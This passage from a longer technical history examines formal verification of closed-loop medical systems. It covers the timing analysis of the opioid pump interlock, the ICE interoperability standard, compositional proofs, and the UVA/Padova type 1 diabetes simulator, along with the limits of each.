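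The verified timing would still depend on assumptions about how long the hardware takes and about the sensing circuit. Pajic and colleagues represent that circuit as a delay between two limits. This covers a signal that arrives late, but not a beat too weak for the circuit to detect or a pulse in one chamber that the other chamber's lead registers as a beat. In both of those cases, the program can meet every deadline while responding to the wrong events.

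## 2007–2014: A safety interlock for patient-controlled pain relief

A patient-controlled pump can work exactly as programmed and still give a fatal overdose. Opioids slow breathing, and a large enough dose stops it, so staff have to notice slowed breathing in time. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that patients go unmonitored more than 90% of the time when nurses chart their vital signs every four hours.

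The University of Pennsylvania group that had worked on the generic pump, together with Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital, proposed an interlock that stops the pump when the patient's condition worsens. A pulse oximeter clipped to the patient's finger measures heart rate and oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. A computer called the supervisor receives the readings and can stop the pump. Until then, the pump delivers the dose the nurse programmed, plus the extra doses the patient requests.

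Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues report in a poster, *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, that their group showed a working system at the 2007 meeting of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, where it won first place among the scientific exhibits. Few if any products then connected separate devices in a closed loop. In *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* (2010), Arney, Pajic and colleagues analysed a simple controller from the literature and found that it could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures. Pajic and colleagues (2012) then described the full verification method in a journal paper with the same title as the poster.

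### Two models and one number

The group divided the patient's possible states into regions. In the critical region, the patient is in imminent danger. The alarming region around it is not yet dangerous but would worry a clinician. The supervisor stops the pump as soon as a reading falls in the alarming region, and the question is whether the pump stops before the patient reaches the critical region.

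The group needed both of its tools to answer this. Simulink can model the curves of a patient's oxygen and drug levels, but each simulation covers only one run. UPPAAL can check every run, but its clocks all advance at the same rate, so it cannot model those curves. The group therefore used the continuous model to find the critical time, the shortest time in which a patient can pass from the alarm threshold to the critical threshold. It then used this number in a timed-automata model of the oximeter, network, supervisor, pump and patient, and checked the timing in that model.

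Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, a set of slides, give the simplest patient model. Oxygen saturation S falls towards a floor C_min:

S(t) = C_min + A·e^(−αt)

Here A is the distance from the floor at the start, and α sets how fast the patient deteriorates. Let H₁ be the alarm threshold, which the patient crosses at time t₁, and H₂ the critical threshold, crossed at t₂. Then:

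H₁ − C_min = A·e^(−αt₁)

H₂ − C_min = A·e^(−αt₂)

Dividing the first line by the second removes A and leaves e^(α(t₂−t₁)) on the right. Taking logarithms gives the critical time:

t_crit = t₂ − t₁ = (1/α)·ln((H₁ − C_min)/(H₂ − C_min))

The formula does not depend on how high the patient's oxygen was before it began to fall. It applies only if the floor lies below H₂; otherwise this patient never becomes critical.

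### Adding up the delays

Mangharam and Pappas list the worst case for each delay between the patient's crossing of the alarm threshold and the end of the drug's effect:

| Delay | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Oximeter produces a reading | 1 s |
| Network | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor decides | 0.2 s |
| Pump processes the command | 0.1 s |
| Pump stops | 2 s |
| Patient's inertia, the time the drug takes to affect the patient | 10 s |
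| Total | 13.8 s |

The interlock is safe if this total is no longer than the critical time. A reading and the command that follows it both cross the network, so the 0.5 seconds must cover both trips.

Suppose, for illustration, that the alarm threshold is 95%, the critical threshold 90% and the floor 70%. The logarithm is ln(25/20), or 0.223. A patient with α = 0.01 per second takes 22.3 seconds to go from 95% to 90%, which leaves 8.5 seconds to spare. With α = 0.02 per second, the critical time is 11.2 seconds, and the patient becomes critical before the interlock takes effect, even though the devices and their verified software are the same.

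The limit for these thresholds is α = 0.016, but the patient's floor also matters. If the first patient's floor were 50% instead of 70%, the critical time would fall from 22.3 to 11.8 seconds, and the interlock would fail to protect that patient too. The proof doesn't cover patients who deteriorate faster than the fastest one in the model.

A designer can make the pump stop earlier by raising the alarm threshold. For the patient with α = 0.02, the threshold would have to be about 96.4%. Healthy people often have readings between 95% and 100%, so the pump would stop unnecessarily for many patients and leave them in pain. Lee and colleagues describe this trade-off and say that finding the exact boundaries was beyond the scope of the case study.

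### What UPPAAL proved

The group checked three properties of the timed model: the patient never enters the critical region; if a reading falls below the alarm threshold, the pump eventually stops; and if oxygen falls below another level, labelled the pain threshold, it eventually rises above it again. As with the alarm for a paused pump, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a late response can violate only the first property.

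Its formula refers to a variable called samplebuffer, which, judging by its name, holds the oximeter's samples. If so, the property covers only the sensor's readings, as does the proof for air in the line.

The method is conservative because the timed model assumes every patient's oxygen falls as fast as the fastest patient's, and allows every component to be as slow as its worst case. In a real run, oxygen may fall more slowly or the reading may come sooner, and either leaves more time to stop the pump. So if the pump always stops in time in the timed model, it also does in the detailed one. Pajic and colleagues give this relationship between the two models as the reason to trust the result.

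The verification does not cover patients whom the detailed model describes wrongly, and the case study simplified the patient a great deal. Lee and colleagues report that it assumed a linear relationship between the drug's concentration and the vital signs, to avoid modelling how the drug acts on the body. Many patients also receive extra oxygen after surgery. Sng and colleagues point out that this can keep oxygen saturation normal while breathing fails, so staff recognise the problem only late. For such a patient, some of the time available to intervene has passed before the reading crosses any threshold. Lee and colleagues note that a sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide would show the problem much sooner, but it is more expensive and more invasive.

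The 10 seconds for patient inertia is the least well-supported number in the sum. Mangharam and Pappas give no source for it, and engineers cannot look it up in a data sheet. Another version of the slides (Mangharam and Pappas, 2012) leaves it out, which reduces the total to 3.8 seconds. With that total, the interlock would also protect the patient with α = 0.02.

Ten seconds also looks short. The pump that Sng and colleagues later tested starts with 7 minutes between doses, so that each dose has time to take effect before the next. If a patient receives a dose a minute before reaching the alarm threshold, oxygen could keep falling for several minutes after the pump stops, because the drug is already in the body. The interlock can prevent the next dose, but the last one has to be small enough to be safe by itself.

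### A range of patients

The journal version replaces the single known patient with a range. Its model of the body is linear:

dx/dt = A·x + B·u

y = C·x

Here x is the amount of drug in each of three compartments, u is the infusion rate and y is the vital signs that the oximeter measures. The matrices A, B and C describe one patient (this A is unrelated to the A in the oxygen curve). Pajic and colleagues let the matrices lie anywhere within stated regions and used methods from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs for systems known only approximately. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting critical time as the minimum over all combinations of parameter values.

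The critical time used in the proof has to be a minimum, so that no patient in the range can become critical sooner. The 2012 slides refer to an upper bound on this time, which would not ensure safety because a patient could become critical before then.

For more complicated patient models, Mangharam and Pappas suggest finding the critical time by simulation. This is practical but gives a weaker guarantee, because a simulation tries only a finite number of virtual patients. If it misses the patient with the shortest critical time, the value passed to UPPAAL is too large, and the proof applies to a safer population than the real one.

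If the range for α is wide, such as 0.005 to 0.02, the patient who deteriorates fastest determines the critical time for everybody, and the design fails even though most patients in the range would be safe. Mangharam and Pappas propose using separate values according to facts such as the patient's weight. This only helps if weight predicts how fast a patient deteriorates, which is a medical question. Their future work includes a better patient model, with more realistic dynamics and variation between people. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (2019) asks developers of similar devices for critical care to also allow for changes within one patient.

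### When the network fails

The sum of delays applies only if the stop command arrives. If the hospital network drops it, a pump that waits for a command keeps running as programmed. The patient is then no better protected than without the interlock, though staff may believe otherwise. Zhao and Yang (2017), in *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, summarise the early work as showing that closed-loop control is achievable if the network is reliable and delivers messages within tight time limits.

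The Penn group's remedy was to have the supervisor send the pump permission to run for a limited time, instead of commands to start and stop. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) calls this permission a ticket. The supervisor renews it while the readings are good. If the network goes down, the ticket expires and the pump stops by itself.

Somebody still has to calculate how long a ticket may last. Take the patient with a critical time of 22.3 seconds, and suppose that the last ticket to get through is based on a reading of exactly 95%, after which the oxygen falls as fast as the model allows. The ticket reaches the pump and takes effect up to 1.8 seconds after the patient had that oxygen level. When it expires, the pump needs 2 seconds to stop and the patient's inertia adds 10. The ticket may therefore last at most:

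22.3 − 13.8 = 8.5 seconds

If the reading was 98%, the patient takes 33.6 seconds to fall to 90%, and the ticket can last almost 20 seconds. For the patient with α = 0.02, no ticket based on a reading of 95% is short enough. The supervisor would have to withhold permission at that reading, or the hospital would need faster equipment.

Short tickets also mean that a brief network fault interrupts pain relief. Zhao and Yang describe a related scheme that reduces this problem. The supervisor sends each device a list of settings for the coming rounds, and a device that receives nothing new works through the list, which ends with a fail-safe setting.

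Feng and colleagues use the ticket to compare the interlock with an ordinary pump. A pump that handles tickets correctly infuses only when an ordinary pump would, and never faster. So even if a ticket is based on a false reading, the patient receives no more drug than the ordinary pump would have given. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a model of the patient.

The safety argument assumes that people behave as before. Feng and colleagues warn that nurses may check patients less often because a machine is monitoring them, or choose a more aggressive dose because they expect the system to correct itself. If the programmed dose is higher, the comparison with the ordinary pump no longer shows that the patient is safe. The researchers propose training and a reliable alarm for failures of the loop, neither of which a model checker can verify. The argument is part of a larger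 assurance case for networks of devices.

### Why insulin has no such safe state

An expired ticket is safe because stopping an opioid pump does little harm. The patient may be in pain, and Lee and colleagues call stopping safe only for a reasonable length of time, but the dangerous error is to keep the pump running when it should stop.

Too much and too little insulin are both dangerous, and Mangharam and Pappas write that closed-loop glucose control has "no trivial fail-safe mode". Stopping the pump when glucose is falling helps, but slowly, and leaving it off for hours harms the patient. When an insulin ticket expired, the pump would need a safe fallback, such as returning to a preset background rate, and whether that rate is safe again depends on the patient.

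The glucose sensor is also less accurate than the oximeter. Lee and colleagues put its relative error at up to 15%, which is large compared with the narrow target range, and consider the oximeter fairly accurate in the range that matters to clinicians. Drugs that maintain blood pressure raise the same difficulty as insulin. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review of pumps for such drugs, still treats safe behaviour after the loss of a component as something designers have to work out, and describes human supervision as essential.

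### Pumps that pause, tested on patients

A group in Singapore has tried a similar idea on patients. *A case series of vital signs‐controlled, patient‐assisted intravenous analgesia (VPIA) using remifentanil* (Leong, Sng and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in women in labour, with a very short-acting opioid. Sng and colleagues then tested a morphine pump on 19 women after planned open gynaecological surgery.

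Each press of the button gives 1 milligram of morphine, if enough time has passed since the last dose. The pump shortens or lengthens this waiting time according to the patient's requests and vital signs. It averages oxygen saturation and heart rate over 15 seconds, and pauses when they cross a safety threshold. If they have recovered by the end of the pause, dosing resumes with a longer wait between doses. If not, the pump raises an alarm. Critically abnormal values trigger an emergency stop, after which a doctor or nurse must review the patient and restart the pump. The pump also pauses if it receives no reading for a whole 15-second period, on the same principle as an expiring ticket.

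| Event | Patients, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Oxygen below 95% at least once | 19 |
| Below 95% for more than 1 minute | 13 |
| Below 95% for more than 5 minutes | 6 |
| Below 90% for more than 1 minute | 2 |
| At least one pause | 14 |
| At least one emergency stop | 10 |

No patient had a clinically significant breathing problem. After 24 hours, the median pain score was 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 on movement, and all the patients said they were satisfied. The pauses, a median of five per patient, therefore did not make the pain relief unacceptable. This matters because people will switch off an interlock that stops the pump too often.

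The study, which had no control group, provides much less evidence about whether the pump prevents harm. Sng and colleagues note that their patients spent a median of 1.9% of the time with oxygen saturation below 95%, compared with about 65% on the first night after surgery and 40% on the second in an earlier study of other patients. They suggest that the pump may explain the gap, but differences in the patients and their care could explain it equally well. They also cite a rate of respiratory depression of up to 5% with patient-controlled opioids. Even at that rate, a group of 19 patients would have no cases more than a third of the time.

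The study also excluded people with sleep apnoea or significant lung disease, who are at higher risk and may well be the fast patients on whom the critical time depends. A 2026 review, *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, found a similar gap in research on the therapy in general. Most studies cover patients after surgery outside intensive care, and there is little evidence on non-surgical patients in intensive care.

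Sng and colleagues report that artefacts in the signal could cause false alerts. Averaging helps to smooth them out, but it adds to the delay in the Penn calculation. If the oximeter's delay rose from 1 second to 15, the total would be 27.8 seconds, too long even for the slower patient in the example. The Singapore group planned better sensors and a monitor for breathing rate, and called for larger trials that include higher-risk patients. The open-access medical literature since mid-2020 appears to contain no such trial.

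## 2009 onward: Treatment loops assembled from separate devices

The Penn group chose the oximeter, network and pump for its interlock, so it could add up their delays. A hospital may instead connect one company's monitors to another's pumps through its own network and run a third company's software, so no single company has built or tested the whole loop. Lee and colleagues call such a combination a virtual medical device. It exists only once a clinician connects the parts at the bedside, and those models may never have worked together before.

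Besides pain relief, such connections could help in surgery. Staff sometimes pause a patient's ventilator for a few seconds during an operation so that moving lungs do not blur an X-ray. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (Zarneshan, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which an anaesthesiologist, distracted by dropped film and a jammed operating table, forgot to restart the ventilator, and the patient died. In throat surgery, a laser can ignite the oxygen in the breathing tube, so the surgeon and anaesthesiologist have to warn each other before each cut. Software connected to both machines could enforce the right order of steps.

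### The Integrated Clinical Environment

In 2006 the standards organisation ASTM International began work on a common architecture for such systems. It drew on earlier work by a Massachusetts General Hospital programme that Goldman directs, according to the MD PnP Program's *ICE Standard*. ASTM published the result in 2009 as F2761, the Integrated Clinical Environment (ICE) standard. It covers equipment from different manufacturers that works as one system for a single seriously ill patient. Lee and colleagues describe the main parts, and their own implementation adds a data logger:

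| Part | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clinical application | Contain the treatment rule and a list of the devices it needs |
| Device | Conform to a published description of its sensors, actuators and commands |
| Supervisor | Run the applications and stop them from interfering with one another |
| Network controller | Track the connected devices, authenticate them, and deliver readings and commands on time |
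| Data logger | Record messages so that investigators can reconstruct what happened |

The 2009 document sets out the architecture but does not give detailed requirements for each part. ASTM planned four more documents, on the network and equipment interface, device models, supervision, and safe integration. ASTM later transferred the standard to the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which reissued the original text as *Medical Devices and Medical Systems* (2019).

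The next part to appear, AAMI's *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022), covers the recording, storage and playback of data logs for safety and forensic analysis. If a patient is harmed, the log may be the only way to find out whether the oximeter sent its reading late, the application did not act on it or the pump did not carry out a command. Lee and colleagues add that a log must resist tampering and reveal any that occurs.

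### A proof that does not need to know the pump

The developer of a clinical application can prove a conditional statement: if the oximeter, network and pump behave as the application assumes, the pump stops in time. Each manufacturer separately shows that its own device meets its published guarantees. The two results fit together if, for every part,

guarantee of the part ⇒ the application's assumption about that part

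In compositional, or assume-guarantee, reasoning, engineers verify each device separately under stated assumptions about the others, then compare those assumptions with what the other devices guarantee. The comparison often involves only a few numbers, so software can make it when somebody plugs in a device.

Take an oximeter that sends readings to a monitoring application, with the timing parameters that Zarneshan and colleagues use. The manufacturer guarantees that a reading stays valid for a time R_pub and that the oximeter needs at most L_pub to pass it to the network. The application assumes that a reading still has at least R_sub of its validity left on arrival, so that there is time to act on it. If L_m is the network's longest delay, the parts fit when

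L_m ≤ R_pub − L_pub − R_sub

If R_pub is 5 seconds, L_pub is 0.5 seconds and R_sub is 3 seconds, the network must deliver every reading within 1.5 seconds, so a network that guarantees delivery within 1 second is fast enough. If the hospital switches to an oximeter whose readings are valid for only 4 seconds, the limit falls to 0.5 seconds and the same network is too slow. The proof about the application is the same in both cases.

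Lee and colleagues describe the Medical Device Coordination Framework, an open-source implementation of ICE that makes such checks. It does not let a clinician start an application if a required device is missing or the system cannot currently respond fast enough. When an application starts, the framework reserves the capacity the application needs. It also rejects any device without a valid certificate.

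Some failures appear only during treatment. In Zarneshan and colleagues' scheme, the oximeter's manufacturer declares the shortest interval between readings but not the longest. If the gap between readings exceeds the application's limit, the application receives a "slow publication" failure and must respond safely, for example by letting the pump's permission expire.

The validity time is a harder problem because it depends on the patient. In the critical-time example from the interlock work, oxygen saturation falls from 95% towards a floor of 70%. Over 5 seconds it drops by 1.2 percentage points in one patient and 2.4 in another. The oximeter's manufacturer, who knows neither the patient nor the application, has to choose one validity time for both patients. It would be safer for the oximeter to declare only a reading's age and leave the patient model to the application.

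Devices that pass the check individually can still delay one another's messages on a shared network. Zarneshan and colleagues therefore modelled a PCA interlock with an oximeter, an exhaled carbon dioxide monitor, an application and a pump. Their model checker tried the possible orders and delays of messages, which produced about 1.06 million states, or 750,000 after they merged states that the timing rules treat alike.

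This search covers only timing. The printed application commands the pump to stop after each abnormal reading and to run after each normal one. A normal carbon dioxide reading that arrives just after a low oxygen reading would switch the pump back on. The timing rules cannot detect this error, and the researchers leave the application's logic to later work.

### One proof in three formalisms

Murugesan, Sokolsky and colleagues joined two existing proofs in *Linking abstract analysis to concrete design*. One was the UPPAAL proof of the interlock, which models the pump as three small automata. The other covered much more detailed software for the generic PCA pump. They wanted to know whether the detailed pump could replace the simple one without invalidating the proof about the patient.

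At the top level, UPPAAL again showed that the pump eventually stops and that the patient's oxygen saturation then recovers, this time with thresholds of 90% and 91%. Recovery depends on the caregiver not restarting the pump. Despite its name, the variable samplebuffer in these formulas represents the patient's true saturation, so the properties describe the modelled patient and not just the oximeter's readings.

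The researchers modelled the pump's structure in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, which describes components and the connections between them. The AGREE tool attaches assumptions and guarantees to each component and checks that the components' guarantees imply those of the whole system. The researchers modelled the behaviour of each software component in Stateflow and checked it with Simulink Design Verifier.

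The verification required seven properties of the pump, such as "infusion cannot begin until somebody has programmed the pump and the caregiver has started it". These follow from 11 properties of the pump's software, together with properties of the hardware and of an added component that translates signals. The 11 software properties follow from 21 properties of the alarm, infusion and configuration components.

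The two pump models did not match at first:

| Simple pump in the loop model | Detailed pump | How Murugesan and colleagues reconciled them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor sends the stop command | An operator can stop it at any time | Allowed a stop command at any moment in the simple model |
| Infuses at exactly the background rate between patient doses | Can also deliver other prescribed doses | Weakened the property to "at least the background rate" |
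| Has no paused state | Pauses for alarms | Assumed that no alarm pauses the pump |

Because of the assumption about alarms, the proof does not cover a stop command that arrives while the pump is paused. Twelve sensor conditions can pause the detailed pump, including air in the line and an open door. A pause by itself does not cause an overdose, but a pump that ignored the stop command and resumed after the alarm would be dangerous. Murugesan and colleagues ask engineers to review the assumption by hand for each pump.

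The tools also have limits. AGREE calculates with exact fractions, whereas most software rounds its numbers. It also cannot express a requirement that something must eventually happen. Murugesan and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because developers can usually state a deadline instead.

If a hospital bought a different pump, the new manufacturer would have to prove the seven pump properties under the same assumptions, but nobody would need to repeat the proof about the patient, oximeter and supervisor.

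### Architecture models of the open PCA pump

Kansas State University's open PCA pump also has an AADL model. *Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump using the AADL*, by Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues, describes 121 component types and implementations. A safety subsystem has hardware and software separate from those that run the infusion.

The researchers added rules for how an error entering a component affects its outputs. Their software can trace a fault forward to its consequences, or a harm back to its causes. In one chain, somebody presses the dose button too often, the control software raises the flow, and the patient receives opioid while breathing is already failing, which can lead to cardiac arrest. The categories follow ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing medical device risks, so manufacturers could use the resulting reports in their risk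 files.

An analyst writes these rules by hand, so the software cannot find a route that nobody described. The analysis also covers only the pump, so it leaves out an external oximeter, which could interrupt the chain above.

Zarneshan and colleagues report that Larson and colleagues had addressed the loop itself in 2013. Larson's team modelled the PCA monitoring application in AADL and used the BLESS theorem prover to show that each component's state machine meets its interface specification and that the components together meet the system's main requirements.

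### Lost messages and an untrusted supervisor

Expiring tickets and lists of future settings protect a single pump when the network fails, but devices that depend on each other need further protection. If the supervisor tells the ventilator to cut the oxygen and the laser to fire in the same round of messages, and only the laser receives its command, the laser fires into a tube full of oxygen. Zhao and Yang consider it intractable to guarantee delivery to both devices in time over a network that sometimes delays messages. They propose that the supervisor command the ventilator first and the laser in a later round, after the ventilator has confirmed.

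These designs assume that the supervisor is neither broken nor under an attacker's control. Zhao and Yang drop this assumption by running several copies of the supervisor. To tolerate f faulty or compromised copies, the system needs 3f + 1 copies, and a device carries out a command only after f + 1 of them have sent the same one. For f = 1, the system needs four copies and a device needs two matching commands, at least one of which must come from a sound copy. Before issuing commands, the copies exchange the devices' readings so that they all work from the same information. This adds only one exchange of messages to each round, because the supervisor needs no data from earlier rounds.

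The copies do not protect against a mistake in the application, since all four would produce the same wrong output. An attacker who gets into one copy could probably get into the others the same way, unless they run different software.

The lack of memory also rules out some useful applications. Lee and colleagues tested an alarm that combines four vital signs on stored data from nine patients after heart surgery. It was active for 55% of the time that the standard alarms were, and it covered nine of the ten times staff intervened. They suggest that the tenth intervention depended on a trend in the readings. Zhao and Yang's supervisor could follow a trend only if the devices sent their earlier readings again.

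### Who is the manufacturer?

Regulators usually assess a complete system from one company. Lee and colleagues write that loops assembled at the bedside do not fit existing approval routes. They found no consensus on whether regulators should mandate particular standards, certify components separately or involve third-party certifiers. The preferred approach under ICE is separate certification, in which the hospital buys devices, applications and a platform that regulators have already assessed.

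The oximeter's manufacturer could then be responsible for the guarantees it declares, and the application's developer for the proof that relies on them. The hospital's responsibility is less clear. It supplies the network, and Lee and colleagues describe hospital networks as often ad hoc, highly complex and built up over decades. Zarneshan and colleagues leave it to the system integrator to make sure the loop works as network performance varies, and when a loop is assembled at the bedside, the integrator is the hospital.

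An assurance case can divide the argument in the same way. In theirs, Feng and colleagues assume that the pump already has its own safety case, and claim only that the loop is at least as safe as the pump alone with respect to overdose. Supporting this claim requires showing that the hazards added by the loop are acceptable, that the loop removes some of the pump's existing risk, and that this benefit outweighs the added risk. A pump manufacturer could prove in its own safety case that its pump handles tickets correctly, whoever later writes the application.

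Feng and colleagues call their argument preliminary and outline the evidence without supplying it. Their claim covers only overdose, so it leaves out patients whose pain relief stops because of a false reading. To show that the benefit outweighs the risk, a developer would need patient data, which a proof about the devices cannot provide.

The FDA has applied a similar idea to insulin treatment. In 2018 and 2019 it created separate device categories for glucose sensors, pumps and dosing algorithms designed to work with other companies' products.

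### Standards and products in 2026

The ICE standard remains voluntary, and the British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the 2019 edition as current. A companion standard, AAMI/UL 2800, sets safety and security requirements for systems of connected devices. Researchers at the University of Rostock and the company SurgiTAIX have worked on another family of standards, IEEE 11073 SDC, and measured the delays in software that implements it.

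Widespread use depends on manufacturers. FDA staff and employees of Medtronic, Philips, GE Healthcare and B. Braun sat on the AAMI group responsible for ICE. But the 2019 edition still says most acute care devices are not designed to work together. Lee and colleagues give commercial reasons for this, including the extra regulatory work and the profit from selling matched sets of devices.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* describes similar obstacles for pumps that deliver blood-pressure drugs. Most of the systems tested on patients need proprietary interfaces or custom software that is hard to obtain outside research. The route to approval is still not fully defined in most jurisdictions.

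The review also cites two studies with documented communication failures between the controller and the pump. It attributes such failures, which delayed or prevented dose changes, to third-party drivers and mismatched protocols. It warns that a controller stable with one monitor and pump may become unsafe with another pair that takes longer to carry out commands. A check at connection time could catch this, but only if the declarations include the whole delay from measurement to dose.

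Because stopping these drugs can be unsafe, the review recommends regular signals that confirm the connection, an acknowledgement for each command, and a switch to a predefined safe mode when delays grow too long. It accepts reuse of the last reading only for very short gaps. Clinical studies often do not report how many readings or commands were lost, so it is hard to estimate how often these safeguards would be needed.

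## 2007 onward: Virtual patients for testing insulin controllers

The opioid interlock only has to decide when to stop a pump, so a simple curve for falling oxygen was enough to verify its timing. An insulin controller chooses a new dose every few minutes, so testing one requires a model of how glucose responds to any sequence of meals and doses. Groups at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the best-known model of this kind, the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that 32 academic groups had used the simulator.

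### The meal model

The simulator grew out of a model of a single meal that Dalla Man, Rizza and Cobelli published in 2007. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the equations as adapted for type 1 diabetes. They track 12 quantities:

| Part | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Glucose | In the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly; in slower tissues, mainly muscle and fat |
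| Meal | Solid food in the stomach; liquid in the stomach; glucose in the gut |
| Insulin | In the liver; in the blood |
| Insulin's effect | One delay for muscle and fat; two in a row for the liver |
| Insulin under the skin | Clustered molecules, as the pump delivers them; single molecules, which the body absorbs more easily |

The two glucose equations are:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁·Gp + k₂·Gt

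dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁·Gp − k₂·Gt

Gp is the glucose in the blood and fast tissues, and Gt the glucose in the slower ones. EGP is the glucose that the liver and kidneys produce, and Ra is the glucose arriving from the meal. Uii is the constant consumption of the brain and red blood cells, and E is the loss in urine, which starts only above a threshold. Insulin acts on two of these flows:

EGP = kp1 − kp2·Gp − kp3·XL

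Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X)·Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

XL and X follow the blood insulin level with a delay, so a dose keeps working after that level has fallen. The parameters kp3 and Vmx, the most important of the model's 26 free parameters, set how strongly the liver and the muscles respond to insulin (their insulin sensitivity).

Blood measurements alone cannot determine all of these. If glucose rises only a little after a meal, the gut may have absorbed the meal slowly or the insulin may have worked well, and many combinations of parameters fit the same curve. The 2007 model therefore used data from 204 healthy people who ate a meal containing labelled glucose. During the meal, researchers infused two more tracers into a vein, one at the rate they expected glucose from the meal to enter the blood and the other at the rate they expected the liver to release it. The tracers let them estimate each flow separately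 and fit each part of the model to its own flow.

### From 204 healthy people to 300 virtual patients

Fitting the model gave a set of parameter values for each of the 204 people. The mean and covariances of these sets define a joint distribution, and each random draw from it is a virtual patient. The covariances describe how the parameters vary together. Drawing each parameter separately would ignore these relationships and produce combinations that are rare or impossible in real bodies.

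Healthy people make their own insulin, so the developers replaced that part of the model with absorption from under the skin, using average values from the literature. They also changed some other averages, assuming, for example, that the liver produces more glucose in type 1 diabetes, that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults, and that adolescents are less sensitive. They kept the covariances of the healthy adults, so the virtual children vary around their own averages as healthy adults do. This produced 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

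The virtual population still varies widely. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) lists virtual adults who need between 21 and 98 units of insulin a day. One unit covers between 4.6 and 21.1 grams of carbohydrate, depending on the patient.

At first only a consortium of research groups could use all 300 virtual patients. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes the commercial version, which has 30, ten for each age group. Simglucose, a free Python version, also has 30. Some papers count 33 because they add an average patient for each group. Smaller groups are more likely to miss rare patients. If 2% of adults respond unusually to insulin, a random group of ten has about an 82% chance of including none of them, compared with 13% for a group of 100.

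### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop insulin controllers. In April it permitted a clinical trial of a controller based on simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator, argue that a large simulated population represents differences between people better than a small animal trial. Simulation is also much faster. According to *Diabetes Technology* (2012), simulating one patient's day takes less than two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 patients takes less than ten minutes.

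The decision covered one step on the way to tests in people. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that claiming FDA approval would be premature, and that simulation must precede clinical trials but cannot replace them. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions only for a single meal. Later papers often omit these limits. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026), for instance, describes the simulator as approved and extremely reliable. Even the 2009 paper goes beyond a single meal, with a demonstration in which a virtual patient eats three meals a day for three identical days.

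A multinational trial in 2008 and 2009 tested a controller in people after tests in simulation. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports 5 episodes of low glucose overnight with the controller and 23 without it. Time in the target range rose from 64% to 78%. These results are good evidence for the controller but weaker evidence for the simulator, because one success does not show how many bad controllers would also have passed the simulated tests.

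### Rejecting a controller and certifying one

Unlike the random heart, which allows any sequence of beats, a virtual patient responds in one definite way to a given sequence of meals and doses. Let V be the set of virtual patients. Then the two possible conclusions need different evidence:

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reject the controller | It harms some patient in V, and a real person could respond like that patient |
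| Certify the controller | It is safe for every patient in V, and every real patient, in every condition, responds like one of them |

Failure in one believable virtual patient is enough to reject a controller. In an example from Kovatchev and colleagues, a controller gave a virtual patient too much insulin after meals, and the patient's glucose fell too low a few hours later. A clinical study of a similar controller had reported the same problem. Kovatchev and colleagues add that different settings might have worked better, so the simulation is evidence against the settings tested but not necessarily against the controller's design.

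Simulation can also cover accidents that nobody could test on a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump stuck at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour, in virtual patients who start at 110 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dl). Glucose below 70 mg/dl counts as low. A patient who is very sensitive to insulin reaches that level after 37.5 minutes, and a very insensitive one after more than two hours. By 37.5 minutes the pump has delivered 94 units, about two days' supply for the average virtual adult. An alarm at 70 mg/dl would therefore come much too late, even if the model's timing is somewhat wrong.

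Certification is much harder, because the controller must also be safe for people who are not in the simulator. Even if the simulated patients were a perfect random sample of real ones, 300 safe results would still leave statistical uncertainty about the controller's safety.

### Low glucose

Visentin tested how well the virtual patients cover real ones, using data from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes in the US, Italy and France. Each spent two 22-hour stays in hospital and ate dinner and breakfast, which gave 96 glucose traces. For each trace, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin and picked the one whose glucose curve fitted best:

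| | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or harmlessly wrong when glucose was low | | 86.4% | 40.7% |
| Accurate or harmlessly wrong when glucose was normal or high | | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Time with low glucose | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The version of the simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 produced about half as many episodes of low glucose as the real patients had. A controller that caused dangerously low glucose could therefore have passed the simulated tests.

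Two changes in 2013 addressed this. Insulin lowers glucose more strongly when glucose is already low, so Dalla Man and colleagues replaced Vmx·X in the equation for uptake with:

Vmx·X·(1 + r₁·risk)

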